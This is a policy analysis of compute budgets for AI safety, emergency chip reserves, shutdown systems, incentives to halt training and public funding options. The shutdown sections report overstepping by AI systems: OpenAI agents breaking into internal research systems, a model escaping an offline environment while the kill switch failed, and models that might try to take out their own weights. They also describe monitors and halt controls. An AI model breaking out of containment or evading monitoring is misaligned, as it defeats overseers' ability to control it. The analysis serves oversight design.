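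Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers every later risk. Half of the learning in the model needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Nearly tripling the safety share, from 5 percent to 14.8, therefore speeds up learning by only 36 percent.

Taking safety compute from capability research delays capability advances, while taking it from customers does not. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also leaves people exposed for longer at each level of danger and postpones the day when capability research ends and releases its chips. If customers can use those chips as soon as they are released, they lose a lot from the delay, and it is better to take the safety compute from customers now. If they can't, the delay matters less, and capability research should contribute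 too.

Gan calls the dividing line the funding threshold, and it falls where customers would receive 63.5 percent of compute once the frontier is finished. If customers could use all the freed chips, they would receive 95 percent, which is above the threshold, so they should pay. If they could use none, they would stay at 45 percent, and research should pay as well.

| Allocation | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
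|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, at a constant rate | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | The rest | 51.0% |
| Best constant split if customers can't use freed chips | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% |

In these results, the timing of safety work matters more than the source of its compute. Early safety work protects against nearly all the danger to come, and customers lose less because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then. Taking compute from customers, mostly early on, brings the risk within one percentage point of the risk under the best plan Gan tested that also cuts research. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach reduces it to about 14 percent, and the threshold stays the same.

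The threshold changes with other assumptions. It falls to about 37 percent if extra service never loses its value to customers, and rises to 240 percent, or in one extreme case nearly 60,000 percent, if that value drops quickly. Above 95 percent, research should contribute whatever customers can use. The same is true if capability research already takes more than 64 percent of compute. Anthropic was just below that point in 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI, with about $4.1 billion spent on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. In the first half of 2026, at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should now come from slowing capability research, but acknowledges that the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could still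 be below 64 percent.

The model assumes that danger ends with the takeoff period and that the regulator can see how the company uses its chips and enforce rules on that use. It includes only one company and uses a deadline to represent that company's rivals. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk, so Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), treats this as the central uncertainty.

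Gan studies ongoing safety research, so the main numbers don't show how large an emergency reserve should be, since idle chips produce no knowledge. The advice to spend early doesn't apply either, because research done this year still helps next year, while a reserve protects people only while someone maintains it.

Gan's estimates of what each use loses when chips are taken from it do carry over. In Gan's model, moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research delays the end of the 18-month period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Taking the point from customers instead would reduce the value of their service by about 1.1 percent. A 1 percent reserve that sat idle throughout would cause roughly one of these losses, depending on which use gave up the chips, and a smaller loss if researchers could use it between emergencies. The three-day delay and a $222 million bill are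 two measures of the same sacrifice, but a company that fears losing a race might find the delay easier to accept.

Everyday safety research could also use the reserved chips when there is no emergency. The software would then already be vetted, and the staff would already have permission to handle dangerous models. The research would stop during an emergency, but the people doing it might be needed for the investigation anyway. This arrangement is an inference, not something Gan proposes. A company that adopted it should not count the chips both as part of its safety budget and as an addition to it.

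### Promises and measured shares

OpenAI made the best-known pledge of compute for safety in July 2023. It promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. The amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total compute would shrink as the total grew. If the total doubled every year, the pledged compute would be 10 percent of it after one year and 2.5 percent after three.

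The team that was supposed to receive the computing power lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Citing people familiar with the team, Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The pledge had no public schedule and no outside check. An emergency reserve would be even easier to put off, because no team of researchers would be asking for the chips every week.

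Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research compute between July 13 and July 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Gan notes that the estimate rests on best-effort labels for that one week. The estimate also covers only research compute, so if research used 73 percent of Anthropic's total compute, safety's share of the total would be about 4.4 percent.

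Outside proposals go much higher. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that at least a third of research budgets should go to safety and ethical use, and the AI Futures Project's example reserves at least 25 percent of compute for published safety research and at least 70 percent for customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, comes closer to an emergency rule with its proposal to set danger thresholds for automated AI research and encourage companies to move resources to safer uses only after they cross one. None of these proposals sets chips aside for investigating an emergency. The accord that six AI and chip companies reached with the White House in September 2026 doesn't either, and Gan points out that it sets no amount of compute for safety at all.

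Any such rule needs a way to tell what a chip is being used for. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But counting chips is easier than judging their purpose. Testing whether a model can break into computers may make it safer, but it may also show engineers how to make it better at breaking in.

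Dean and Larsen would have each company log every job with its owner, the type of chip, the hours used, and the code and data. AI systems and people would sort the jobs, counting anything that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capability research, and an independent auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat this basic version but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent.

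Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to err towards classifying work as capability research. They acknowledge that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect rule. The simplest definition that companies couldn't evade would count everything an AI company does as capability research, but it would give companies no reason to move chips to safety.

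A 6 percent error could hide a 1 percent reserve. But an auditor can check a reserve without classifying every job in the company, by asking for the chips and seeing how many become available, how quickly, and whether the vetted software runs on them.

### Chips outside the AI companies

If an AI company holds the reserve, investigators depend on the company they may be investigating, as METR did. The idea of a public reserve goes back at least to 2024, when *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, discussed a chip reserve as a possible government policy tool.

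A government would do better to keep its emergency chips running in a data centre and let other people use them than to stockpile them in a warehouse. Unlike oil in a government reserve, which is still useful decades later, chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. A chip in a warehouse also has no power, cooling or network connection, so it couldn't help in the first days of an emergency.

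A government might not need to own any chips for evaluations. Epoch AI estimated that the best-funded AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though their share may be growing. A government could pay a cloud company that doesn't develop advanced models of its own for the right to interrupt some of its customers. At $3 an hour per chip, keeping 1,000 chips idle would cost about $26 million a year. If renting them to customers who accept interruptions recovered 80 percent of that, the government would pay about $5 million a year, plus the cost of vetting the software and testing the arrangement.

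Outside chips would work well for reading records, which investigators can copy. Testing the dangerous model there is harder, because someone would have to send its weights to another data centre during an emergency, when thieves or the model itself might be trying to get them out. The reserve for these tests probably has to be in the developer's buildings, under the control of people who don't answer to its research managers.

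## Shutdown systems: the cost of keeping them and the cost of using them

To stop a dangerous model, a company has to notice the danger, decide to act, halt the model and later restart it safely. OpenAI rebuilt its arrangements for all four steps in 2026. Its accounts include a figure for the cost of detection, but not for the other steps.

### What each part costs to keep

**Detection.** OpenAI runs small detectors that check a model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which need more computing power because they read the model's reasoning and actions in full. OpenAI puts the overhead of this monitoring at roughly 20 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that OpenAI won't pass this cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed how much of its computing it monitors. If a company spent $22 billion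 a year on compute, Anthropic's rate in the second quarter of 2026, and monitored a tenth of it, the monitoring would cost about $440 million a year, most of which counts as everyday safety spending.

**Decision.** OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, it allows up to another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI gives no cost for the on-call rota. Filling one post day and night takes about five people, so one post each in safety, security and research would take about 15. Assuming each person costs $1 million a year, the rota would cost about $15 million a year.

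In November 2026 OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks every job in which researchers run a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system covers all research on OpenAI's most advanced models. The company's public products have separate controls. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the monitors can pause a job themselves if the risk is high enough. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the jobs it covers get no output until it is working again.

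Stopping everything when the control fails is safer than letting everything run, but it makes each breakdown expensive. If half of the $22 billion of compute depended on such a control, and the control failed 0.1 percent of the time (about nine hours a year), the idle chips would cost about $11 million, on top of the engineers' pay.

To restart a model after a shutdown, staff need saved versions they trust, tests for the fault that caused the stop, and a standard for deciding when to resume. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small example. OpenAI paused its employees' access to a model built for long tasks after the model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, the company wrote new tests from those failures, added monitoring and gave users more control.

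| Part | Yearly cost of keeping it ready | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | About 20 percent of the computing monitored | Little extra |
| Decision | Unpublished; $15 million in the example | Staff time, and blame if the alarm is false |
| Stop | Unpublished; $11 million plus engineers in the example | Lost training time, interrupted customers |
| Restart | Unpublished | Weeks of engineering, and sometimes a training run that staff have to repeat |

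### What OpenAI's pauses cost

On July 20, after finding that its agents had broken into its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It restored a restricted version fairly quickly, then reviewed the affected jobs one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release.

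On August 7, tests suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, so OpenAI restricted work on it further. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes this as possibly the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model because of such concerns. On August 18, many jobs and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still paused. Forkast reported that Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal".

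*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after August 7, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the reinforcement learning jobs OpenAI analysed. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that total use fell by only about 2 percent, so few chips sat idle and the main loss from the August restrictions was probably the delay to Astra.

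In the first weeks, by contrast, reinforcement learning fell sharply after July 20, and most of the Astra-class work that continued until August 6 was done to test the new security measures. OpenAI has not published what this cost.

The cost of a delay depends on how much the model would have earned in that time. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, releasing it two weeks late postpones about $460 million of revenue. The company gets much of that later, unless a rival wins the customers first.

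OpenAI stopped again in the autumn, after a research model escaped on September 20 from an environment meant to keep it offline. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* reports that the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that its fixes worked and had run more simulated attacks.

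This pause has no published cost either. Moving chips to other work could not recover all of the losses, because OpenAI abandoned the training of the model involved and planned a new run.

The September failure also shows that a fast halt does little good without the steps before it. The 35 seconds that OpenAI now promises start at the decision to stop, whether that comes from a person or the monitoring system. Under its August targets, up to an hour could pass before that decision.

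Rivals didn't have to stop at the same time. During the August pause, Anthropic said it didn't need to slow down because its safeguards were good enough. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but expected market pressure to affect how long it lasted.

Both pauses affected research and training. Switching off a public product would cost more, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came to about $90 million a day. Its customers would have losses too, and some of them may use the model to run a hospital or a bank. Those losses should factor into the decision even though the developer wouldn't bear most of them.

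### Why paying for readiness doesn't secure a stop

A power plant that sits idle most of the year earns the most when the grid operator calls on it. In the Texas storm of 2021, a 1,000-megawatt gas plant that kept running could have earned $927 million. Its owner might have failed to prepare it for the storm, but had a strong financial reason to run it if it worked.

An AI developer loses money when it uses its halt control. Suppose a company spends $60 million a day on compute, and stopping a suspicious training run for a day wastes a third of it, or $20 million. Staff think there is a 1 percent chance that the alarm is real, in which case stopping would prevent $10 billion of harm. If the company would bear 5 percent of that harm, the calculation is

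value of stopping to everyone = 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

value of stopping to the company = 1% × $500 million = $5 million

The stop would leave society as a whole $80 million better off after costs, but the company would lose $15 million. A government could pay the company $50 million a year to maintain an excellent shutdown system, and the company would still lose $15million by using it, because it would receive the $50 million either way. The company's decision would change only if it were paid for stopping, penalized for not stopping, or ordered to stop.

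Two other differences make the problem worse. A grid operator decides when a plant should run and can check on a meter whether it did, while an AI developer usually decides for itself whether to stop. And if a stop works, the disaster doesn't happen, so the executive who ordered it has to explain a delayed model and may never be able to prove that the alarm was real.

### Orders, triggers and outside authority

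The simplest remedy is a law that requires developers to have a shutdown system and use it in defined circumstances. The expected fine for breaking the law has to exceed what the company saves by not shutting down. If a shutdown costs $20 million and the regulator would detect only half of violations, the fine has to be more than $40 million.

Existing rules may not cover the settings where OpenAI's July and September incidents began. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets California's law on advanced AI and the EU's AI Act. Its processes apply to released models but only "in some cases" to models used internally, where the concern is a model getting around human oversight. Both incidents involved models in research. A mandate aimed at emergencies would have to cover training and testing as well as products.

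A company can decide in advance which events will stop a run, before anyone knows whose project will suffer. OpenAI has at least one such rule. It trains models without an internet connection, and if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Because the stop is automatic, staff can't talk themselves into waiting, as the people on call did in June 2026 when they advised that a test could continue.

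The drawback is false alarms, but the sizing rule suggests tolerating many of them. If a stop costs $20 million and prevents $10 billion of harm when the alarm is real, stopping is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 500 is real. The company in the example, counting only its own losses, would stop only if at least one in 25 were real.

Short pauses narrow that gap. If staff stop the run for an hour while they check, the cost falls to about $830,000, and even the selfish company should pause if one alarm in 600 is real. So it makes sense to let software order short pauses freely and to reserve negotiation for long ones. This works only if the run can restart within minutes, because if it needs a day to recover from every pause, an hour's check loses a day of training.

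A trigger that stopped every company at once would also remove the fear of falling behind competitors. US stock exchanges use a similar rule: a 7 percent fall in the main share index halts all trading for 15 minutes, so no trader can profit by trading while others wait. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry-wide slowdown (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). A month later, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* stressed how hard it would be to get all the leading developers to agree to a slowdown.

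A joint halt also carries a legal risk. TechSpot links an antitrust lawsuit to statements by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic in favour of slowing down. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to produce less, so the companies would be safer if a government had ordered or approved the halt.

An outside regulator that can order a stop doesn't lose any training time by doing so. In 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The station stayed shut for about two years and its owner lost a lot of money, but the commission didn't have to persuade the owner that stopping was in its interest.

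A regulator that doesn't bear the cost of stopping could also be too quick to stop. If it is blamed for disasters but not for wasted training time, it has a reason to halt runs on weak evidence. One answer is to let it order a short pause alone and require a second body, such as a court or an expert panel, to approve anything longer. An outside regulator also needs access to the monitoring data. The nuclear regulator keeps its own inspectors at each power station, and an AI regulator without an equivalent would depend on the developer to tell it that something was wrong.

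### What electricity customers get for stopping

Shutdown orders work badly if companies can hide the problem, so some schemes pay people to stop. The longest record of this is in electricity. At the price set by PJM, a US grid operator, for the year from June 2026, a factory that promises to cut its demand by 10 dependable megawatts in an emergency earns about $1.2 million. The factory may lose a shift or two of production, which the fee easily covers. But the fee is mostly for the promise, and during Winter Storm Elliott PJM got only about a third of the cuts it expected.

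Paying companies for cutting their electricity use can give them a strong incentive to do it. In August 2023, a month of extreme heat in Texas, the bitcoin-mining company Riot Platforms reported about $31.7 million in credits for using less electricity and for being ready to cut back, more than three times the value of the bitcoin it mined that month. Riot had bought power in advance at a low price, so when the price rose, it could make more money by switching off its machines than by running them.

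Stopping costs much more for AI chips. In August 2025, PJM proposed letting large new data centres skip the capacity fee if they agreed to be cut off before other customers when supply ran short. Policy Gradients calculates that a 100-megawatt site would save about $12 million a year, or $32,917 a day. The site's 80,000 chips would cost $3.73 billion. At 10 percent interest, leaving them idle would waste $1.02 million a day, 31 times the daily saving.

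That comparison is less damaging to PJM's offer than it looks, because a data centre saves the fee every day and stops only in a shortage. On the same figures, the saving pays for nearly 12 idle days a year. If each chip could instead earn $3 an hour, the saving pays for about 50 idle hours, still more than the 23 hours that the emergency during Winter Storm Elliott lasted. Policy Gradients is more convincing when it objects that PJM could force this status on data centres if too few volunteered. It also argues that developers care far more about getting connected quickly than about the fee.

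*Power Access for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, builds on that preference. It proposes giving data centres a faster or larger grid connection in return for a binding plan to cut demand in emergencies. The grid operator could verify the cuts from live measurements. The paper's author advises a company in this business. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites that use 75 megawatts or more to let the grid operator, ERCOT, cut them off when it has to order blackouts. The law also requires ERCOT to create a separate paid service for large users that volunteer to cut back earlier.

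A government could make a similar trade with AI developers, although nobody appears to have proposed one. It might offer quicker permits or grid connections to a company that agrees to halt its systems on outside orders and passes surprise tests of its ability to do so. The company would benefit even in years without an emergency. If it refused an order to halt, it could lose its grid connection, which is a larger threat than losing a small yearly fee.

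Payments for stopping also attract fraud. According to FERC, a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, ran its own generator less while New England's grid operator was measuring its normal demand. This made the mill seem to draw more grid power than it usually did, and it then collected money for "reductions" when it was only operating as usual. Its owner agreed in 2013 to a $10 million penalty. An AI company could similarly claim that a halted run was about to produce a valuable model, when its engineers had already given up on the run.

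### Culled livestock and the problem of carelessness

Farmers face a choice much like the AI developer's. A farmer who finds a few sick birds can report them and lose the whole flock, or say nothing and hope the disease passes. Unreported disease can spread to other farms, so governments pay farmers for the animals they order them to cull. In 2006, the World Bank and its partners recommended that poor countries fighting bird flu pay roughly 75 to 90 percent of the birds' market value. Farmers hide the disease if the payment is too low, but some might welcome it if the payment is too high.

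Britain's compensation rules for poultry reward farmers for reporting disease quickly. The government pays for healthy birds that it culls but not for birds that are already sick or dead. If a farmer has 100,000 birds worth £5 each and reports when 10,000 are sick, the payment is £450,000. If the farmer waits until 60,000 are sick, it falls to £200,000. In 2022 England began counting the healthy birds at the start of a planned cull instead of the end, so that farmers wouldn't lose money because officials were slow. Compensation for an AI shutdown could shrink in the same way with every hour between the alarm and the shutdown.

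Critics usually object that compensation rewards carelessness, and livestock schemes give this objection some support. The US government has paid poultry farmers more than $1 billion since bird flu returned in 2022, and dozens of commercial farms have had more than one outbreak. Under rules that officials tightened in December 2024, a farm that has had an outbreak is eligible for payment for another only if it passes an inspection of its disease precautions before restocking. Many of the farms with repeated outbreaks may have been unlucky, since wild birds carry the virus, but officials evidently thought unconditional payment gave farmers too little reason to take precautions.

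An invented example shows when the objection holds for AI. Suppose a ten-day pause costs a company $200 million, and without good containment the company has a 50 percent chance each year of needing one. Good containment costs $30 million a year and reduces that chance to 20 percent.

| Share of the cost that compensation covers | What a pause costs the company | What containment saves it each year |
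|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $60 million |
| 40 percent | $120 million | $36 million |
| 75 percent | $50 million | $15 million |
| All | Nothing | Nothing |

Containment is worth its $30 million to the company only if compensation covers less than half the cost of a pause. Above that, the objection is right, and the company does better to be careless and let others pay. But with no compensation, the company may refuse to pause. If it thinks an alarm has a 25 percent chance of being real and would bear $500 million of the harm, carrying on costs it $125 million on average, which is less than the $200 million pause. Compensation must therefore cover at least $75 million, or 37.5 percent of the pause, to make pausing worthwhile. Compensation of 40 percent gives the company a reason both to contain its models and to pause them.

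Nobody could set the share that precisely in practice, and with other numbers no share would serve both purposes. The American rule on inspections is more robust. If the government fully compensated companies that had passed a containment audit and paid nothing to others, a careful company would spend $30 million a year and a careless one would lose an average of $100 million. This works only if the audit is a real test, because a company that could pass with paperwork alone would skip the containment and still get full compensation.

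Valuing the loss is also difficult. British and American livestock schemes pay farmers for culled animals but not for the income they lose while their sheds stand empty. In 2001, Britain culled more than six million animals to control foot-and-mouth disease. The government offered generous standard rates of compensation to speed up the work, and the National Audit Office found that these rates helped push up valuations.

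An AI scheme could likewise pay for things an auditor can check, such as idle chips and training that staff have to repeat. By this measure, OpenAI's August restrictions cost very little, because it moved most of Astra's chips to other work within a week. But it also lost time on its most advanced model while Anthropic carried on. No auditor can reliably price that loss, and a company would have a strong incentive to exaggerate it. A trigger that stops rivals together may therefore do more than a payment to make a long pause acceptable.

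## Who bears the cost: public budgets, levies and insurance

In the United States, the obvious place to look for public money to cover standby fees, retainers and compensation for stopping is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and writes voluntary standards. Its 2026 appropriation would pay for about six weeks of the hypothetical $80 million response team.

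### What Washington has offered CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI, of which up to $10 million could go through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. IFP also counts half of a $10 million loan that covers two years, which brings its total for CAISI to about $15 million.

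The administration requested $28 million for CAISI in 2027, up from a base of $11 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Both the request and the House's version of the budget would cut NIST's laboratory funding by about 14 percent, so any increase for CAISI would come out of a shrinking budget. In April, ARI (2026) and 25 other organisations had urged House leaders to increase funding for both NIST and CAISI, without naming a figure.

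In June the House science committee unanimously backed a bill to authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. A broader draft that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to a summary from Trahan's office. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriations law.

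| Yearly amount | What it is | Can CAISI spend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | 2026 appropriation | Yes |
| $20 million | House committee bill | No, unless Congress passes the bill and appropriates the money |
| $28 million | Administration's request for 2027 | Not yet |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs to do its assigned work | No |
| $100 million | Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill | No, unless Congress passes the bill and appropriates the money |

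Congress had not settled CAISI's 2027 funding by early December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five spending bills on November 12, and its summary of *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for CAISI. Agencies were running on a stopgap law set to expire on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Such laws usually hold spending near the previous year's level.

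Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times as much money as CAISI, its US counterpart, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). The institute's own figure of £66 million a year is consistent with that. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget.

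CAISI has problems besides money. It has had no permanent director since the last one resigned, and it has stopped publishing its test results. It also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Testing budgets are not emergency budgets

Even the $84 million would pay for very little emergency response. IFP's estimate has no line for a team that would respond to an AI emergency. It includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for running tests and following AI progress, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry, and $3.5 million for bringing experts into government. Most of the rest covers support staff, overheads and outside contracts.

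Its formula for computing power implies a budget of about $5.7 million a year. That would cover 14 inquiries as large as METR's in July 2026, but CAISI would already be using the computing power for routine tests. A government could share it between routine tests and emergency inquiries, as an AI company can share reserved chips, if officials agreed beforehand which tests would stop.

The draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan) likewise gives CAISI duties that are mostly evaluation, research and voluntary standards, even though it defines a "critical safety incident" to include a loss of control over a model. One duty, setting up "blue-teaming capabilities", comes closer to emergency response, since blue teams practise defending systems against attack.

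A small emergency rota would cost much less than the full response team. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so a round-the-clock rota of 15 people would cost roughly $5.3 million a year. That is a small addition to an $84 million budget but more than half of CAISI's 2026 appropriation. An agency that small would probably have to give up much of its testing to pay for the rota.

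The British institute also spends its money mainly on testing and research. Because its budget is larger, Britain has more people who understand advanced models and could help in an emergency, if they could leave their ordinary work.

### Why voters reward relief

Politicians gain little from paying for readiness if voters notice only the relief that follows a disaster. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US disaster spending with county results in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party won more votes where the government had spent more on relief, but spending on preparedness brought no detectable gain. Yet they estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

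Later research supports the finding about relief. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller (2011) estimated that the German government's response to the 2002 Elbe flood raised the governing party's vote share by about 7 percentage points in the affected areas that year, and that about a quarter of the gain remained at the next election. John Gasper and Andrew Reeves (2011) found that American voters punished presidents who refused a governor's request for disaster aid and rewarded the governors who had asked.

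These later studies tested responses to disasters, not preparation for them, so there is less evidence that preparedness wins no votes. Researchers also disagree about the reason. Healy and Malhotra blame short-sightedness, but Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019) show in a mathematical model that sensible voters could behave the same way. If voters can't tell whether a flood wall is necessary, they may suspect that a politician is building it to benefit friends. Relief doesn't raise the same suspicion, because everyone can see the flood.

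If Gailmard and Patty are right, proof that the capacity works could make preparedness more popular. A government could publish the results of surprise drills of its AI safety capacity, so that voters could judge it even in a year without an emergency. If voters are simply short-sighted, publishing the results would change little, and the funding would need protection from annual budget politics.

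### Money that outlasts the budget year

Suppose a team's funding depends on a yearly vote, and each vote carries a 10 percent chance that legislators cut the team. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. If legislators voted on five years of funding at a time, with the same risk at each vote, the team would face only two votes in ten years, and its chance of lasting would rise to 81 percent.

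In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion for ten years under Project BioShield, so that companies developing vaccines and drugs against biological and other attacks could count on a buyer. This gave firms more assurance than a yearly budget could, but it didn't bind later legislators, who moved some of the money to other health programmes and returned to yearly funding when the ten years ended.

Multi-year funding suits the salaries of a standing team. Activation costs need automatic release, in which a law names the event that unlocks the money and an official can then spend it without waiting for a vote. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has had a rapid response fund of this kind since 2019, and the US government drew $105 million from it in early 2020, before Congress passed its first emergency law on COVID-19.

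In 2021 Congress created a similar fund for cyber incidents, the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund, with $100 million over five years. CISA can use it once the homeland security secretary declares a significant incident. An attack by AI agents might qualify, but a dangerous model still inside its developer's network might not. A response would do the most good at that stage, so an AI fund would need a trigger that covered credible threats as well as visible damage.

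Automatic release can pay for specialists who already exist, but it does nothing to create the team.

### What the White House accord commits companies to

The AI industry could pay instead. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

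- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Mascellino's account of the two-page accord mentions no fund, fee or minimum budget, and no duty to keep a response team. Companies will presumably pay for their own controls and audits, which could be expensive. If an auditor finds that a halt control doesn't work, the accord lets the company decide how much to spend on repairing it.

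The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. A company that cut its emergency staff would therefore risk embarrassment but no penalty.

### Funds filled before the accident

The law requires some other industries to pay into a common fund. US banks finance the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails. Large banks pay between 0.025 and 0.42 percent a year on their assets minus their own capital, depending mainly on how risky the FDIC judges them to be. If a bank's assets minus its capital came to $100 billion, it would pay $25 million a year at the lowest rate and $420 million at the highest.

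The FDIC's insurance fund also pays for the staff who close failed banks, so it covers readiness as well as losses. Both weakened during years when few banks failed. Between 1996 and 2006 most banks paid nothing, because the fund had reached its legal target and Congress had restricted further charges. The FDIC's staff fell from more than 15,000 in the early 1990s to fewer than 5,000 by 2007. When banks began failing in 2008, the FDIC had to hire quickly, and by the end of 2009 the fund was $20.9 billion in deficit. The FDIC made banks pay three years of premiums in advance, about $46 billion, when many could least afford it.

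Congress has raised the minimum target for the FDIC's deposit insurance fund and removed the limit that had stopped premiums, but the fund still needs topping up after a large failure. After Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank collapsed in 2023, the FDIC imposed a special charge, mostly on larger banks, to recover an estimated $16.3 billion.

The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund has a simpler charge. Congress set it at 5 cents per barrel of oil in 1990 and later raised it to 9 cents, which brought in roughly half a billion dollars a year. The fund pays for clean-up when the polluter is unknown or won't pay, and tries to recover the money afterwards. Oil companies must also keep private responders under contract. The Coast Guard can draw on $50 million a year from the fund without a vote in Congress, which lets it start work before establishing who is to blame.

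Quiet years weakened this fund too. The tax lapsed at the end of 1994 and didn't return until 2006. In 2010 the emergency portion was too small for the Deepwater Horizon spill, and Congress had to pass a law letting the Coast Guard draw repeated advances of up to $100 million from the main fund.

An AI fund with the same design would need a rule that kept the charge in place after a long period without an emergency. It should also pay for drills and salaries before it starts saving for large losses. Otherwise the fund could grow to billions of dollars without a team to spend them on.

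### Charges on every firm after the accident

US nuclear companies keep most of the money that would cover a major accident until one happens. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of each large reactor must carry $500 million of ordinary liability insurance. If an accident anywhere in the country causes more damage than that, the owners of every reactor must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5 percent for legal costs if necessary. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together come to roughly $16 billion.

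The industry has never had to pay the second layer. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which ordinary insurance covered. If the owners had prepaid the whole $16 billion, the money would have sat in a fund for decades.

But money collected after the event arrives slowly. No owner has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in a year, so the second layer would raise at most $2.4 billion a year and take more than six years to pay in full. Critics also object that the law limits the industry's liability, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear any losses above the cap unless Congress acts. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that this limit on liability was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor.

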